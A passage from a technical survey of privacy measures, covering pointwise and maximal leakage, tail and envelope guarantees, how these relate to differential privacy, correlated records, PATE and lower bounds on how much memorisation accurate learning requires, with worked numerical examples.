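Researchers in quantitative information flow, who study how much a program's output reveals about its secret input, had already found this in ordinary software. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) describes two programs by Geoffrey Smith, each with a random 64-bit secret. The first outputs the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and outputs the number 1 otherwise. The second always outputs the last nine binary digits of the secret. An attacker with one guess succeeds more than one time in eight against the first program and one time in 2⁵⁵ against the second, even though the mutual information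 between secret and output is 8.2 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second. Lecture slides from Boston University give a general version, in which the secret has 8k bits and both programs leave about 7k − 1 of them unknown on average. As k grows, the chance of guessing the secret from the second program's output approaches zero, while the first program still outputs the secret one time in eight.

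Smith proposed measuring how much an output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. The largest value of this measure over all starting distributions is the maximal leakage, which is reached when all values of the secret are equally likely. In the rare-publication system, the chance of a correct guess rises from one in 2²⁰ to about one in a thousand, so the maximal leakage is 10 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. Here maximal leakage is about 500 times the mutual information, and a longer secret with rarer publication would make the ratio larger.

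Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, so it can hide an output that reveals a lot about the secret. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two mechanisms for three equally likely secrets, both with a maximal leakage of exactly 1 bit. The first outputs the true secret two times in three and otherwise outputs one of the other two at random. The second has an output that appears one time in six and identifies the secret with certainty.

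### Pointwise maximal leakage

Their alternative, PML, applies to one output at a time. It equals the largest PMI that any possible input has with that output. Saeidian and colleagues derive this formula from each of two kinds of attacker.

One attacker tries to guess a function of the data, such as a diagnosis, a whole record, or whether Alice's record is present. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output to the chance that the best guess made without it is correct. Since nobody knows which function an attacker will care about, PML is the largest leakage over all such functions, including randomized ones.

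The other attacker makes a guess and receives a gain, which can be any non-negative function of the guess and the truth. For example, someone with three tries at a password gains 1 if any of them is right, and someone trying to locate a phone gains more the closer the guess is. The leakage for this attacker compares the best expected gain after seeing the output with the best expected gain before seeing it, and PML is the largest leakage over all gain functions.

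The second definition reduces to the largest PMI. An attacker's expected gain is the sum of the gains under each possible input, weighted by the inputs' probabilities. Seeing the output multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of that input's PMI, so it cannot multiply the expected gain by more than 2 to the power of the largest PMI. An attacker who gains only if the data are the input with the largest PMI reaches this limit.

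For an attacker who guesses a function of the secret, the upper limit follows in much the same way, but reaching it depends on choosing the right function. Suppose three-quarters of patients are healthy and a quarter are ill, and that some output raises the chance that a patient is ill to one half. The largest ratio of a diagnosis's new probability to its old one is 2, so the PML is 1 bit. But an attacker who guesses the diagnosis does worse after seeing the output, because the best guess is now right half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. An earlier proposal for a pointwise measure considered only attackers who guess the secret itself, and it was dropped partly because the leakage could be negative. Suppose instead that the attacker guesses a label that is "ill" for the ill patients and A, B or C, chosen uniformly at random, for the healthy ones. Each of the four labels has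 a chance of one quarter beforehand, and "ill" has a chance of one half afterwards, so the success rate doubles, which matches a PML of 1 bit. The same splitting works for any distribution, with a small adjustment when the probabilities don't divide evenly.

PML is never negative, and it is zero only if the output is equally probable under every input. By this measure, Smith's first program leaks 64 bits one time in eight and 0.19 bits otherwise, while the second always leaks 9 bits, a difference that is not visible in the averages.

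A high PML can, however, come from evidence for the wrong dataset. The one-bit model from the first section matches its yes-or-no dataset three times in four. When it doesn't match, the PML is still 0.585 bits, but those bits are evidence for the wrong answer. PML is therefore an upper limit on the PMI of the true dataset, and is sometimes far above it. Nobody can compute PML for a large network, because the maximum runs over every training set that might have been used.

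### What a guarantee can limit

A mechanism's output is random, so its PML is random too, and a designer can choose which feature of the PML's distribution to limit. The strictest guarantee keeps the PML of every output at or below ε. A tail guarantee allows the PML to exceed ε with probability at most δ. An average guarantee limits the maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the average of 2^PML.

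For the rare-publication system, the strictest guarantee is 20 bits, the average guarantee is 10 bits, and the tail guarantee is 0 bits with a failure probability of one in a thousand. All three are correct. The tail guarantee can be 0 bits even though a failure reveals everything, because it doesn't limit how much a failure reveals. Saeidian and colleagues show that a tail guarantee of ε bits with failure probability δ keeps the mutual information to at most ε plus δ times the largest possible PML. Here that bound is 0 + 20/1000 = 0.02 bits, which is exactly what the system leaks on average.

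*Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (2026) still uses the tail version, for an estimator that releases a message at every time step. Another option is to set different limits for different outputs. In *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) give the example of a medical report that is allowed to reveal more about a patient when it reads "healthy" than when it reads "critical". They measure leakage by other distances between the beliefs before and after seeing the output, but the reason for treating each output separately is the same.

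### Repeated releases

Leakage accumulates when someone releases several outputs about the same data. If the first release never leaks more than ε₁, and the second never leaks more than ε₂ whatever the first output was, then together they never leak more than ε₁ + ε₂. For tail guarantees, which let the two bounds fail with probabilities of up to δ₁ and δ₂, the combined bound fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂.

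The second limit has to hold whatever the first output was, even for an attacker whose beliefs that output has already changed, and the same mechanism can leak more to that attacker. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, describe a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record and the published version flips each answer with probability 1/6. For a participant without a record, one published "No" raises the probability of a clean record from 1/2 to 5/6, a leak of 0.74 bits. If a second, independently flipped copy of the answer reads "Yes", the probability returns to 1/2, so the two outputs together leak nothing. But to an attacker who has already seen the "No", the "Yes" leaks 1.58 bits, because it triples the probability of a criminal record from 1/6 to 1/2. A budget of 0.74 bits per release would therefore be too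 low for the second release.

The example also shows that PML can fall as an attacker sees more, but it can't keep falling. Taylor and colleagues prove that with many independent releases the leakage approaches all the information in the secret, provided that different secrets produce different output distributions. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly two distributions can be told apart from repeated observations. The rate depends on the pair of secrets that takes longest to tell apart. In the survey, each further release eventually cuts the chance of a wrong guess by about a quarter, and after fifty releases an attacker who guesses the most common answer is wrong less than once in ten million times.

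### Processing an output further

People usually round a release, summarise it or combine its categories before using it. The strictest privacy guarantee and the average one survive this processing. Saeidian and colleagues found in 2022 that the tail guarantee may not, even though the processing cannot add information about the data. Four years later, Saeidian and colleagues worked out in *Information Leakage Envelopes* how badly the tail guarantee can fail.

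Their example is the mechanism from the first section, which has four equally likely secrets. Outputs 1 and 2 each appear 5% of the time and leak 2 bits, because each can come from only one secret. Outputs 3 and 4 each appear 45% of the time and leak 0.15 bits. The mechanism therefore leaks more than 0.15 bits with probability 10%. If someone reports only whether the output was odd or even, either answer leaks 0.26 bits, so the probability of leaking more than 0.15 bits rises from 10% to 100%.

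Merging the outputs added no information. It spread the large leaks of the rare outputs over the common ones, and a tail guarantee limits only how often the leakage exceeds a threshold. The rare-publication system is a simpler example. Suppose someone intercepts its output and inserts a random 20-bit number in about 0.9% of the cases where it published nothing. A number now appears 1% of the time and is the true secret about one time in ten, so each number that appears leaks 16.7 bits. An attacker who sees the altered output learns less overall, but the probability of a leak above 16 bits is ten times higher.

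In the 2022 paper, Saeidian and colleagues first tried to repair the definition by limiting the leakage of every combination of outputs whose total probability is at least δ. This version still holds after the outputs are processed, but δ no longer limits the probability of failure. For example, if a mechanism gives a yes-or-no answer that is truthful 60% of the time, and both answers are equally likely, every output leaks 0.26 bits. With δ = 0.6, the repaired guarantee is 0.18 bits, which the mechanism always exceeds. They also tried two definitions modelled on differential privacy. One didn't hold after processing, and the other also didn't limit the probability of failure.

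They propose the PML envelope. For a given δ, it is the smallest level that the leakage exceeds with probability at most δ, however the output is further processed. For the four-secret mechanism with δ = 10%, the envelope is 2 bits, the same as the worst single output, because an attacker can relabel a tiny share of the 3s as 1s and of the 4s as 2s. Outputs 1 and 2 then appear slightly more than 10% of the time and leak slightly less than 2 bits, so the leakage exceeds any level noticeably below 2 bits with probability above 10%.

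The envelope is hard to compute in general, but it never exceeds the largest PML of any output, nor the maximal leakage plus log₂(1/δ). For the rare-publication system with δ = 1%, the second limit is 10.0 + 6.6 = 16.6 bits, and the inserted random numbers reach it. With δ = 0.1%, the envelope is the full 20 bits, whereas the tail guarantee was 0. The envelope describes the system's behavior better, but it also removes most of the reason to allow failures. When every output of a mechanism leaks the same amount, as in some designs that maximize utility under a strict limit, the envelope is the same for every δ, so allowing failures has no benefit.

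### The assumed distribution

Calculating PML, like calculating PMI, requires the prior probabilities of the inputs. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* that assuming perfect knowledge of these probabilities is often highly impractical.

Requiring the same limit under every possible distribution is equivalent to local differential privacy, the version of DP that protects each person's data before anyone collects it. The worst case is a distribution that puts almost all of its probability on a single value. Guarding against it takes a lot of noise, even though the real distribution may look nothing like it. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) therefore requires the limit only for a restricted set of distributions, which leaves the released data considerably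 more useful.

Grosse and colleagues obtain such a set by estimating the distribution from samples and drawing a region around the estimate that probably contains the true distribution. They then calculate the worst leakage for any distribution in the region. The resulting guarantee is somewhat weaker than if the estimate were exact, and it fails if the true distribution lies outside the region, though the probability of that shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The method works well for a survey question with a handful of possible replies. It helps much less with a language model, because nobody has a large sample of the training sets that might have been used.

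A bolder reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to consider what each attacker believes. In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) prove that a limit on PML under the true distribution has consequences for attackers with quite different beliefs. Suppose the PML never exceeds 10 bits, so that no output multiplies a probability by more than 1,024. If the most probable value of some attribute of the data has a chance below 1 in 1,024, no output can make any value of that attribute certain for someone who knows the true distribution. An output makes a value certain only if that output is impossible under every dataset where the attribute has a different value, which depends on the mechanism and not on anyone's beliefs. So no output can make the attribute certain for anyone else either.

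Attributes that are easier to predict get no such protection, and Saeidian and colleagues argue that they shouldn't. They discuss an example by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in which an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If that average is published, the attacker can calculate her height. Saeidian and colleagues don't consider this a breach, because the average is a fact about the population that anyone who knew the true distribution could have worked out without the release.

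The theorem is weaker than it may appear, because it counts only certainty as disclosure. With a limit of 10 bits, it allows the probability of an attribute value to rise from one in 2,000 to 51%, and it allows an attacker with different beliefs to end up 99.9% sure of the value. It also covers only attackers who haven't ruled out any dataset that could occur, which excludes someone who already has every record but one. The designer needs the true distribution, or a set of distributions that contains it, to establish the 10-bit limit. DP avoids this requirement, although its critics say it can protect people poorly when their records are correlated.

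## Mathematical results on the link with differential privacy

Unlike PMI, differential privacy (DP) needs no assumption about which datasets were probable. DP still bounds conditional PMI, and the bound is the same whatever the observer believed beforehand.

### From DP to PMI and back

Take DP with ε and no failure allowance, usually called pure DP. Fix the other records and a trained model θ. For any two values z and z′ of the remaining record, the guarantee gives

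e^(−ε) p(θ | z, rest) ≤ p(θ | z′, rest) ≤ e^ε p(θ | z, rest)

The denominator of conditional PMI, p(θ | rest), is the average of p(θ | z′, rest) over all the values z′ that the observer thinks possible. Every number in that average lies between the two limits, so the average does too. Dividing p(θ | z, rest) by it and taking logarithms gives

−ε ≤ PMI(z; θ | rest) ≤ ε nats

The argument does not depend on the weights in the average, so the result holds for every prior, every record and every model that training could produce. With ε = 1, seeing the model can raise or lower the probability of the true record by a factor of at most about 2.7, or 1.44 bits. Some definitions of DP compare a dataset that has a record with one that lacks it. Under these definitions, replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so the limit becomes 2ε. It stays at ε if the denominator leaves the record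 out instead of replacing it.

The upper limit can be tightened when the prior is known. If the true record had probability p beforehand, then a share p of the average is p(θ | z, rest) itself, and only the remainder can be smaller. Therefore

PMI(z; θ | rest) ≤ −ln( p + (1 − p) e^(−ε) )

This is always below ε, but it approaches ε as the record becomes less probable.

Conversely, if conditional PMI never exceeds ε for any prior, training satisfies pure ε-DP. Choose a prior that puts nearly all its weight on z′. The denominator is then almost equal to p(θ | z′, rest), so p(θ | z, rest) can be at most e^ε times as large. In their 2023 work on disclosure, Saeidian and colleagues prove the equivalence in terms of PML, the largest PMI over all possible inputs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had a similar result in 2006, but it required both an upper and a lower limit and covered only yes-or-no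 facts about the data. The upper limit alone is enough, because exchanging z and z′ gives the lower one.

So pure DP is exactly a limit on conditional PMI under the worst prior.

### Randomised response

The simplest example is a survey technique called randomised response. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.75 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Someone whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to report "yes" as someone whose true answer is "no", so ε = ln 3, which is 1.10 nats or 1.585 bits.

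If both answers are equally likely beforehand, this is the one-bit model from the first section. Its scores of 0.585 and −1 bit, and their average of 0.189 bits, are all well within the limit.

Now suppose that only 1% of people would truthfully answer "yes". The probability of a reported "yes" is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.255, most of it from people whose true answer is "no". For a person whose true answer is "yes" and who reports it,

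PMI = log₂(0.75 / 0.255) = 1.556 bits

This is nearly the full 1.585 bits, and it equals the tighter limit with p = 0.01. The mutual information falls to 0.008 bits, because 99% of people have the common answer and reveal almost nothing. Changing the prior from even to 1% cuts the average leakage by a factor of 24 but makes the leakage of a true "yes" nearly three times as large. The probability that this person's true answer is "yes" still rises only from 1% to 2.9%.

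Someone who knows that no answer is rare can use the tighter limit to add less noise. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (Saeidian, Yavuzyılmaz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to histograms, which count how many people fall into each of several categories. The publisher adds Laplace noise to every count. If each person has a probability of at least α of being in each category, and the records are independent, no output can leak more than ε − ln(1 − α + αe^ε) nats about anyone. This is the earlier formula rearranged, with α in place of p. For four equally likely categories and ε = 1, the limit is 0.64 nats instead of 1.

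The simulations used 1,000 records spread evenly over the categories, with the noise set so that either the DP limit or the PMI-based limit had a given value. The tables with the PMI-based limit were closer to the true proportions in every comparison, and the advantage was greatest when the limit was strict. But the advantage depends on α being right. If a person's actual chance of being in their category was 0.1%, the output could reveal almost the full 1 nat about them. The advantage also shrinks as the number of categories grows, because α can't exceed one divided by that number.

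### What a failure allowance changes

The proof no longer holds once DP includes a failure allowance δ. The rare-publication system from the previous section reveals a 20-bit secret one time in a thousand. Changing the secret alters the output only when the system publishes it, so the system satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. When it publishes, the PMI is 20 bits. With any δ above zero, the only limit on the PMI of a single output is the information in the record.

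A limit on how often this happens does survive. Let A be the set of models for which the true record's PMI exceeds some level t above ε. Averaging the DP inequality over the possible replacements for the record gives

P(A | z, rest) ≤ e^ε P(A | rest) + δ

By the definition of A, P(A | rest) is at most e^(−t) P(A | z, rest). Substituting this and rearranging,

P(A | z, rest) ≤ δ / (1 − e^(ε−t))

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and t = 2, the true record's PMI exceeds 2 nats in fewer than one in 60,000 training runs. The inequality does not limit how far above 2 nats the PMI goes in those runs. For long records, these rare large values affect even the average. A system that publishes a one-megabyte file one time in a million leaks 8 bits about it on average, even though δ is only one in a million.

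### Why a low average does not give DP

Pure DP limits every PMI, so it also limits their average, which is mutual information. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) proved that DP limits both mutual information and Smith's measure of how much an output helps an attacker who has one guess. They also showed with two counterexamples that a limit on either measure does not imply DP.

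In the simpler example, a database has a true answer to a query and sends a noisy reply. One true answer, with a prior probability of one in a million, always produces reply number 1. For every other true answer, the reply is chosen uniformly at random from 1,000 possible replies. The mutual information is about 0.00001 bits because the rare answer hardly ever occurs, but when it occurs, its PMI is almost 10 bits. DP fails for every finite ε, since the rare answer never produces reply number 2 and the other answers sometimes do. If the rare answer had a probability of one half, the same system would leak 0.99 bits on average.

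Requiring low mutual information under every possible distribution of the data does not fix this for pure DP, as the second counterexample shows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and the system always replies with one of the 999 false ones, chosen uniformly at random. Even under the worst distribution, the mutual information is only log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. But the system does not satisfy pure DP for any finite ε, because each reply rules out one answer with certainty.

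Alvim and colleagues remark that excluding one possibility out of so many seems quite harmless, and it is when the attacker has no prior knowledge. But an attacker who has already narrowed the answer to two possibilities learns it for certain when the reply is the false one, which happens once in 999 replies. The parameter δ allows this kind of rare failure, and the system satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/999.

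### Cuff and Yu's definition

This suggests that low mutual information under the worst distribution corresponds to approximate DP, the version with a δ. Paul Cuff and Lanqing Yu proved a theorem to this effect in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*. Their condition, mutual-information DP, is

I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε nats, for every record i and every distribution of the data

Here Xᵢ is one record, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Y is the output. The left side is the average conditional PMI of record i. Cuff and Yu point out that most earlier attempts to link DP to information used the unconditional average for the whole database, or a single distribution, and neither can produce an equivalence.

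Pure DP implies mutual-information DP. For a given record and a given rest, the average conditional PMI is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p(θ | z, rest) and the mixture p(θ | rest). The divergence from a mixture is never larger than the average divergence from its components, and each component is the output distribution for a neighbouring dataset. If the log-ratio of two distributions never leaves the range from −ε to ε, their divergence is at most

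ε (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

which is a simplified form of Cuff and Yu's expression. For small ε, this is about ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, a single output can leak 0.14 bits about a record, but the average leakage is at most 0.007 bits, because positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

Mutual-information DP also implies approximate DP. An observer who knows that the data are one of any two neighbouring datasets, and learns only whether the output fell in any given set A, gets no more information than the full output carries. The secret and the reply each have two values. Cuff and Yu show that, among all such systems with a given amount of information, symmetric randomised response separates the two datasets most. The survey with truth probability 0.75 carries 0.189 bits under its worst prior, and its two kinds of respondent differ by 0.5 in their probability of answering "yes". Any mechanism that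 satisfies the definition at 0.189 bits therefore satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5. A simpler but slightly looser rule is that a limit of ε nats gives δ = √(2ε).

Approximate DP implies a limit on mutual information only if either the records or the outputs have a finite number of possible values. Otherwise, a system could publish a record that is a real number, with unlimited precision, one time in a thousand. Its δ would be 0.001, but its mutual information would be infinite. When the number of values is finite, Cuff and Yu's limit grows with the logarithm of that number. For the 20-bit secret, the limit is 0.063 bits, about three times the actual mutual information of 0.02 bits.

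"Equivalence" here means that when the parameters of one definition go to zero, so do those of the other. At the values people use in practice, the conversion can be almost useless. Suppose that a record is a text of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, and that training satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Cuff and Yu's theorem is for ε = 0, so we first convert this guarantee to one with ε = 0 and δ = 0.46. The theorem then limits the average leakage to about 7,400 bits, most of the record. Pure DP with ε = 1 would limit it to 0.67 bits. Saeidian and colleagues' equivalence between pure DP and the worst-case PMI has the same ε on both sides, and they describe Cuff and Yu's as weaker for their purposes.

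Mutual information makes some facts easy to prove. For example, if two releases use independent noise, their limits add. Cuff and Yu give an example where this fails because the noise is shared. One release is a record scrambled with a random key, and the other is the key. Neither reveals anything by itself, but together they reveal the record.

The definition also protects groups less than pure DP does. Pure DP with parameter ε protects two records together with parameter 2ε. Cuff and Yu describe a system with two records that usually outputs a fixed symbol. With a small probability, say 1%, it instead compares the records and publishes their value if they match, or reports that they differ. To someone who knows one record, the output reveals at most whether the other is the same, so the average leakage is at most 0.01 bits. But if both records are copies of one 20-bit number, the system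 publishes that number in 1% of releases, and a longer number would leak more. Cuff and Yu suggest that the weaker group protection could be an advantage, since pure DP also limits how much anyone can usefully learn from a small dataset, but it is a drawback for people who share private information, such as a couple with the same address.

### Drawing from a posterior

Bayesian models provide another case where the average is low and pure DP fails. In the earlier example with ten normally distributed numbers, one draw from the posterior leaked 0.069 bits about the tenth number on average. Suppose that the tenth number changes from x to x′. The log-ratio of the two probabilities of the draw θ is

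(x − x′) ( θ − (x + x′)/22 )

This has no upper limit, because a normal distribution gives some probability to arbitrarily large values of θ. Restricting the records to a fixed range would not create a limit, but it would allow a finite ε with a small δ. Without that restriction, no finite ε is possible with a small δ, because two extreme records can put the two posteriors arbitrarily far apart.

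The average stays low because extreme records and extreme draws are rare under the model. For a particular record, the conditional PMI is at most ½ ln 1.1 + x²/2.2 nats, which is 0.72 bits for x = 1 and 16.5 bits for x = 5. The second limit would almost never be reached, because the draw would have to land about fifteen standard deviations from the centre of the posterior.

Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) prove in *Privacy for Free* that if the log-likelihood of every record lies between −B and B for every parameter value θ, releasing one posterior draw satisfies pure DP with ε = 4B, whatever the prior. Replacing a record changes the posterior probability of θ by a factor of at most e^(4B). The new record's likelihood replaces the old one's, which contributes a factor of at most e^(2B). The normalizing constant also changes by a factor of at most e^(2B), because it is an average of likelihoods.

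The resulting ε can be large even for harmless-looking models. Suppose that each record is "yes" or "no" and the parameter is the probability of "yes", restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9. The least probable answer has a likelihood of 0.1, so B = ln 10 and e^(4B) = 10,000. This model allows a tighter bound than the theorem's, because the likelihoods of "yes" and "no" never differ by more than a factor of nine. The two changes together therefore contribute at most a factor of 81, or 4.4 nats. If the observer's expectations match the model's, the shortcut log p(x | θ) − log p(x | rest) gives a limit of ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The DP limit is higher because DP has to allow for observers with other expectations.

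To reach a smaller ε, Wang and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood by ε/(4B) before sampling, which flattens the posterior and adds randomness to the draw. In large samples, under standard conditions, the draw's error variance is 1 + 4B/ε times the lowest achievable. An ordinary draw has twice the lowest variance, and in the yes-or-no model the theorem's setting for ε = 1 raises that to about ten times the lowest. Wang and colleagues also suggest removing extreme records or giving them less weight, which makes the estimate less sensitive to outliers as well. The normal example would need a similar step because its log-likelihood has no lower limit.

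### When records predict one another

All the limits so far apply to an observer who already has every other record. If the records are independent, this is the most dangerous possible observer. The other records then have the same distribution whatever z is, so averaging the DP inequality over them shows that the PMI of one record is also between −ε and ε for an observer who knows none of them.

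When records are correlated, a release can reveal more to an observer who knows fewer of them. Cuff and Yu imagine a database in which every record is the same yes-or-no value, with both values equally likely. An observer who has all the records but one already knows the last and learns nothing from any release. If there are 1,000 records and someone publishes the number of "yes" records with enough Laplace noise for ε = 0.1, the noise typically changes the count by about ten, while the true count is either 0 or 1,000. An observer who knew no records can then be practically certain of all of them. This is a leak of 1 bit about each person, compared with a limit of 0.14 bits for the observer who has the other 999 records.

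Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, recall a more realistic-sounding example by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala. Bob's medical record contains an attribute valued from 1 to k, and the number of cancer patients in the database is 10,000 times that value. The published number of patients, again with ε = 0.1, is accurate enough that anyone can find Bob's value by dividing it by 10,000 and rounding. If k is 8 and all values are equally likely, the release leaks 3 bits about Bob.

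They also prove that, for any ε above zero, a DP release can leak almost as much about one record as publishing that record would. Their proof uses a database with many records where, with some probability, all the others match the first, and otherwise they form a random pattern. The result still holds if the probability of a full match falls only polynomially as the database grows.

The theorem concerns the worst-case output, which may be rare. Suppose that the first record is 0 with probability 10%, that 1,000 other records all match it with probability 0.1%, and that ε = 0.1. A published count of zero or less makes it almost certain that the first record is 0, which leaks 3.3 bits. But when the first record is 0, such a count would occur only about once in 2,000 releases.

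Whether this is a failure of DP depends on what one thinks DP should guarantee. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) quotes an older definition of disclosure, which is that a release lets someone determine a record more accurately than they could without it. By this definition, Bob has clearly suffered a disclosure. PMI measures disclosure in this sense when it is not conditioned on the other records.

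Supporters of DP instead compare what an observer believes after a release that includes a person's data with what the observer would have believed after a release without that data, as *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) does. For Bob the two are nearly identical, because the 10,000 patients per unit are other people, who would stay in the database if his record were removed. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a causal version of DP that makes this explicit by replacing a record only after the correlations in the data have had their effect. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written by experts on DP and cryptography during a 2021 dispute over the US census, defends a similar position.

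The reply is convincing for other people's records, since Bob can decide whether to take part but can't control what those records reveal about him. It is less convincing when the correlated records are his own. If a person's telephone number appears in ten documents of a training set, and the guarantee covers one document at a time, then pure DP protects the number only with 10ε. The failure allowance δ grows much faster. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one document, Cuff and Yu's formula for groups gives a δ of 0.13 for ten documents and 0.95 for twelve, and it gives no guarantee for thirteen. The obvious remedy is to define a "record" as everything that one person contributed, but this requires knowing who contributed what.

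Other remedies change the definition. Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* proposes a definition that accounts for dependence between records, though so far only between pairs. Free-lunch privacy requires any two databases to produce similar outputs. This limits the PMI of the whole database, and hence of each record, to ε under every prior, however the records are correlated. It also makes the release nearly useless, because the release can then reveal no more than ε about a million records together.

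### Noisy votes of separate models

DP limits are easiest to prove when noise enters at one simple step, as in Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the label for each new example. PATE then adds noise to the number of votes for each class and outputs the class with the highest noisy total. A student model is trained on public examples with these labels, without access to the private data.

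In *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2020) calculate how much the labels reveal about one private record. They assume an attacker who has every other record and can rerun the training of every teacher exactly. The attacker therefore knows every vote except that of the teacher trained on the missing record. They also assume that this one record could change its teacher's vote to anything, so the result doesn't depend on how the teachers learn.

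The measure is the maximal leakage about one record, given all the others. When Laplace noise of scale 1/γ is added to the vote totals, this leakage is at most γ nats per label and kγ nats for k labels. The bound applies to an average over the possible labels, so a single label can leak more. Changing one vote lowers one total and raises another, so the general differential privacy argument allows a single label to leak up to 2γ nats. An unpopular class that wins only because of the noise can come close to that limit.

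The leakage falls as the teachers agree more, because a single vote is then unlikely to change the winner. Saeidian and colleagues prove this for Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and any other noise whose density has a concave logarithm. With eleven teachers, four classes and γ = 0.1, a vote of 5, 3, 2 and 1 leaks at most 0.0850 nats, and a closer vote of 3, 3, 3 and 2 leaks at most 0.0858. With 101 teachers and known votes of 90, 5, 5 and 0, the leakage is at most 0.001 nats.

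Over a thousand labels, the general limit for γ = 0.1 is 100 nats, or 144 bits, which is too high to offer much reassurance. If every vote were as lopsided as the last one, the limit would be 1.5 bits, so accurate teachers improve both the labels and the privacy. However, this lower limit depends on the votes, which depend on the private data, so publishing it could reveal something about that data.

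### A separate limit for each record

Standard DP has one ε for every record. Cuff and Yu also describe personalised DP, in which record i has its own limit εᵢ. The proof at the start of this section still applies because it changes only one record at a time, so the conditional PMI of record i lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ under every prior. The corresponding version of mutual-information DP limits the average conditional PMI of record i to εᵢ.

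Randomised response makes it easy for people to choose their own limits on what their answers reveal. Answering truthfully with probability 0.75 gives a limit of 1.585 bits, and lowering the probability to 0.55 reduces the limit to 0.29 bits. But if people with something to hide choose 0.55 more often, anyone who can see the choice learns from it, and the limit on the answer doesn't cover what the choice reveals.

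These limits are fixed before training and hold for every value the record could have. The PMI of the actual record with the trained model is usually much smaller, as it was for most draws in the normal example. Each limit still assumes an observer who has all the other records. If someone chose 0.55 and their brother, whose true answer is nearly always the same as theirs, chose 0.75, the brother's record may reveal more about that person than their own record does.

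## Mathematical results on how much memorisation learning requires

A training program can keep every PMI at zero by ignoring its data, but the resulting model is useless. To find out how much information about particular records an accurate model must contain, we have to separate it from what the model has learned about the population, because ordinary mutual information counts both.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and publishes the number of heads. If every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, all counts from 0 to 100 are equally likely, so the count carries log₂ 101, or 6.66, bits about the tosses. An observer who already knew the bias would learn only 3.92 bits on average. The other 2.74 bits are about the bias, which the experiment was meant to measure.

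Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, measure memorisation this way. Their observer knows the true distribution P behind the records, so the measure is I(X; M | P), where X is the training set and M is the model. Since the model depends on P only through the training set,

I(X; M | P) = I(X; M) − I(M; P)

The same subtraction works for a single dataset and model:

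PMI(d; θ | P) = PMI(d; θ) − PMI(P; θ)

The last term can be negative. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 80 heads, the published count makes the true bias less probable, with a PMI of −3.1 bits. An unrepresentative sample like this one therefore scores higher when the observer knows P, at 9.7 bits instead of 6.66.

In the coin example, rounding the published result removes most of the memorisation. A result that states only whether at least half the tosses were heads carries 1 bit of information, of which 0.13 bits concern the tosses rather than the coin's bias. Brown and colleagues found learning tasks where no similar simplification removes most of the memorisation.

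### A task that forces memorisation

One of their tasks is a simplified form of language modelling. The population consists of N equally common subgroups, each with a hidden reference string of d random binary digits. Each record names its subgroup and copies the beginning of that subgroup's reference string, up to a random length. Each copied digit is flipped with probability f, and the last one is the label. The model later sees a new record without its label and has to predict it.

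With as many records as subgroups, about 37% of the subgroups have exactly one record in the training set. Let s be the expected number of these, and let ε be the gap in error rate between the learner and the best possible learner with the same number of records. For n = N records, the theorem gives

I(X; M | P) ≥ s · (d + 1)/2 · [ h(f) − h( 2εn / (s(1 − 2f)²) ) ] − n log₂ n

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

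With 1,000 records, strings of 10,000 digits and a 10% chance of a flip, the records that are alone in their subgroup contain at least 863,000 bits of information unrelated to the reference strings. A learner that matches the best possible accuracy must store at least 853,000 such bits in its model. The minimum falls to 723,000 bits if the learner's error rate is 0.1 percentage points above the best, and to 82,000 bits at 1 point. Beyond about 1.2 points, the theorem gives no minimum. Even the best learner errs 34% of the time on subgroups with one record and can only guess on subgroups with none.

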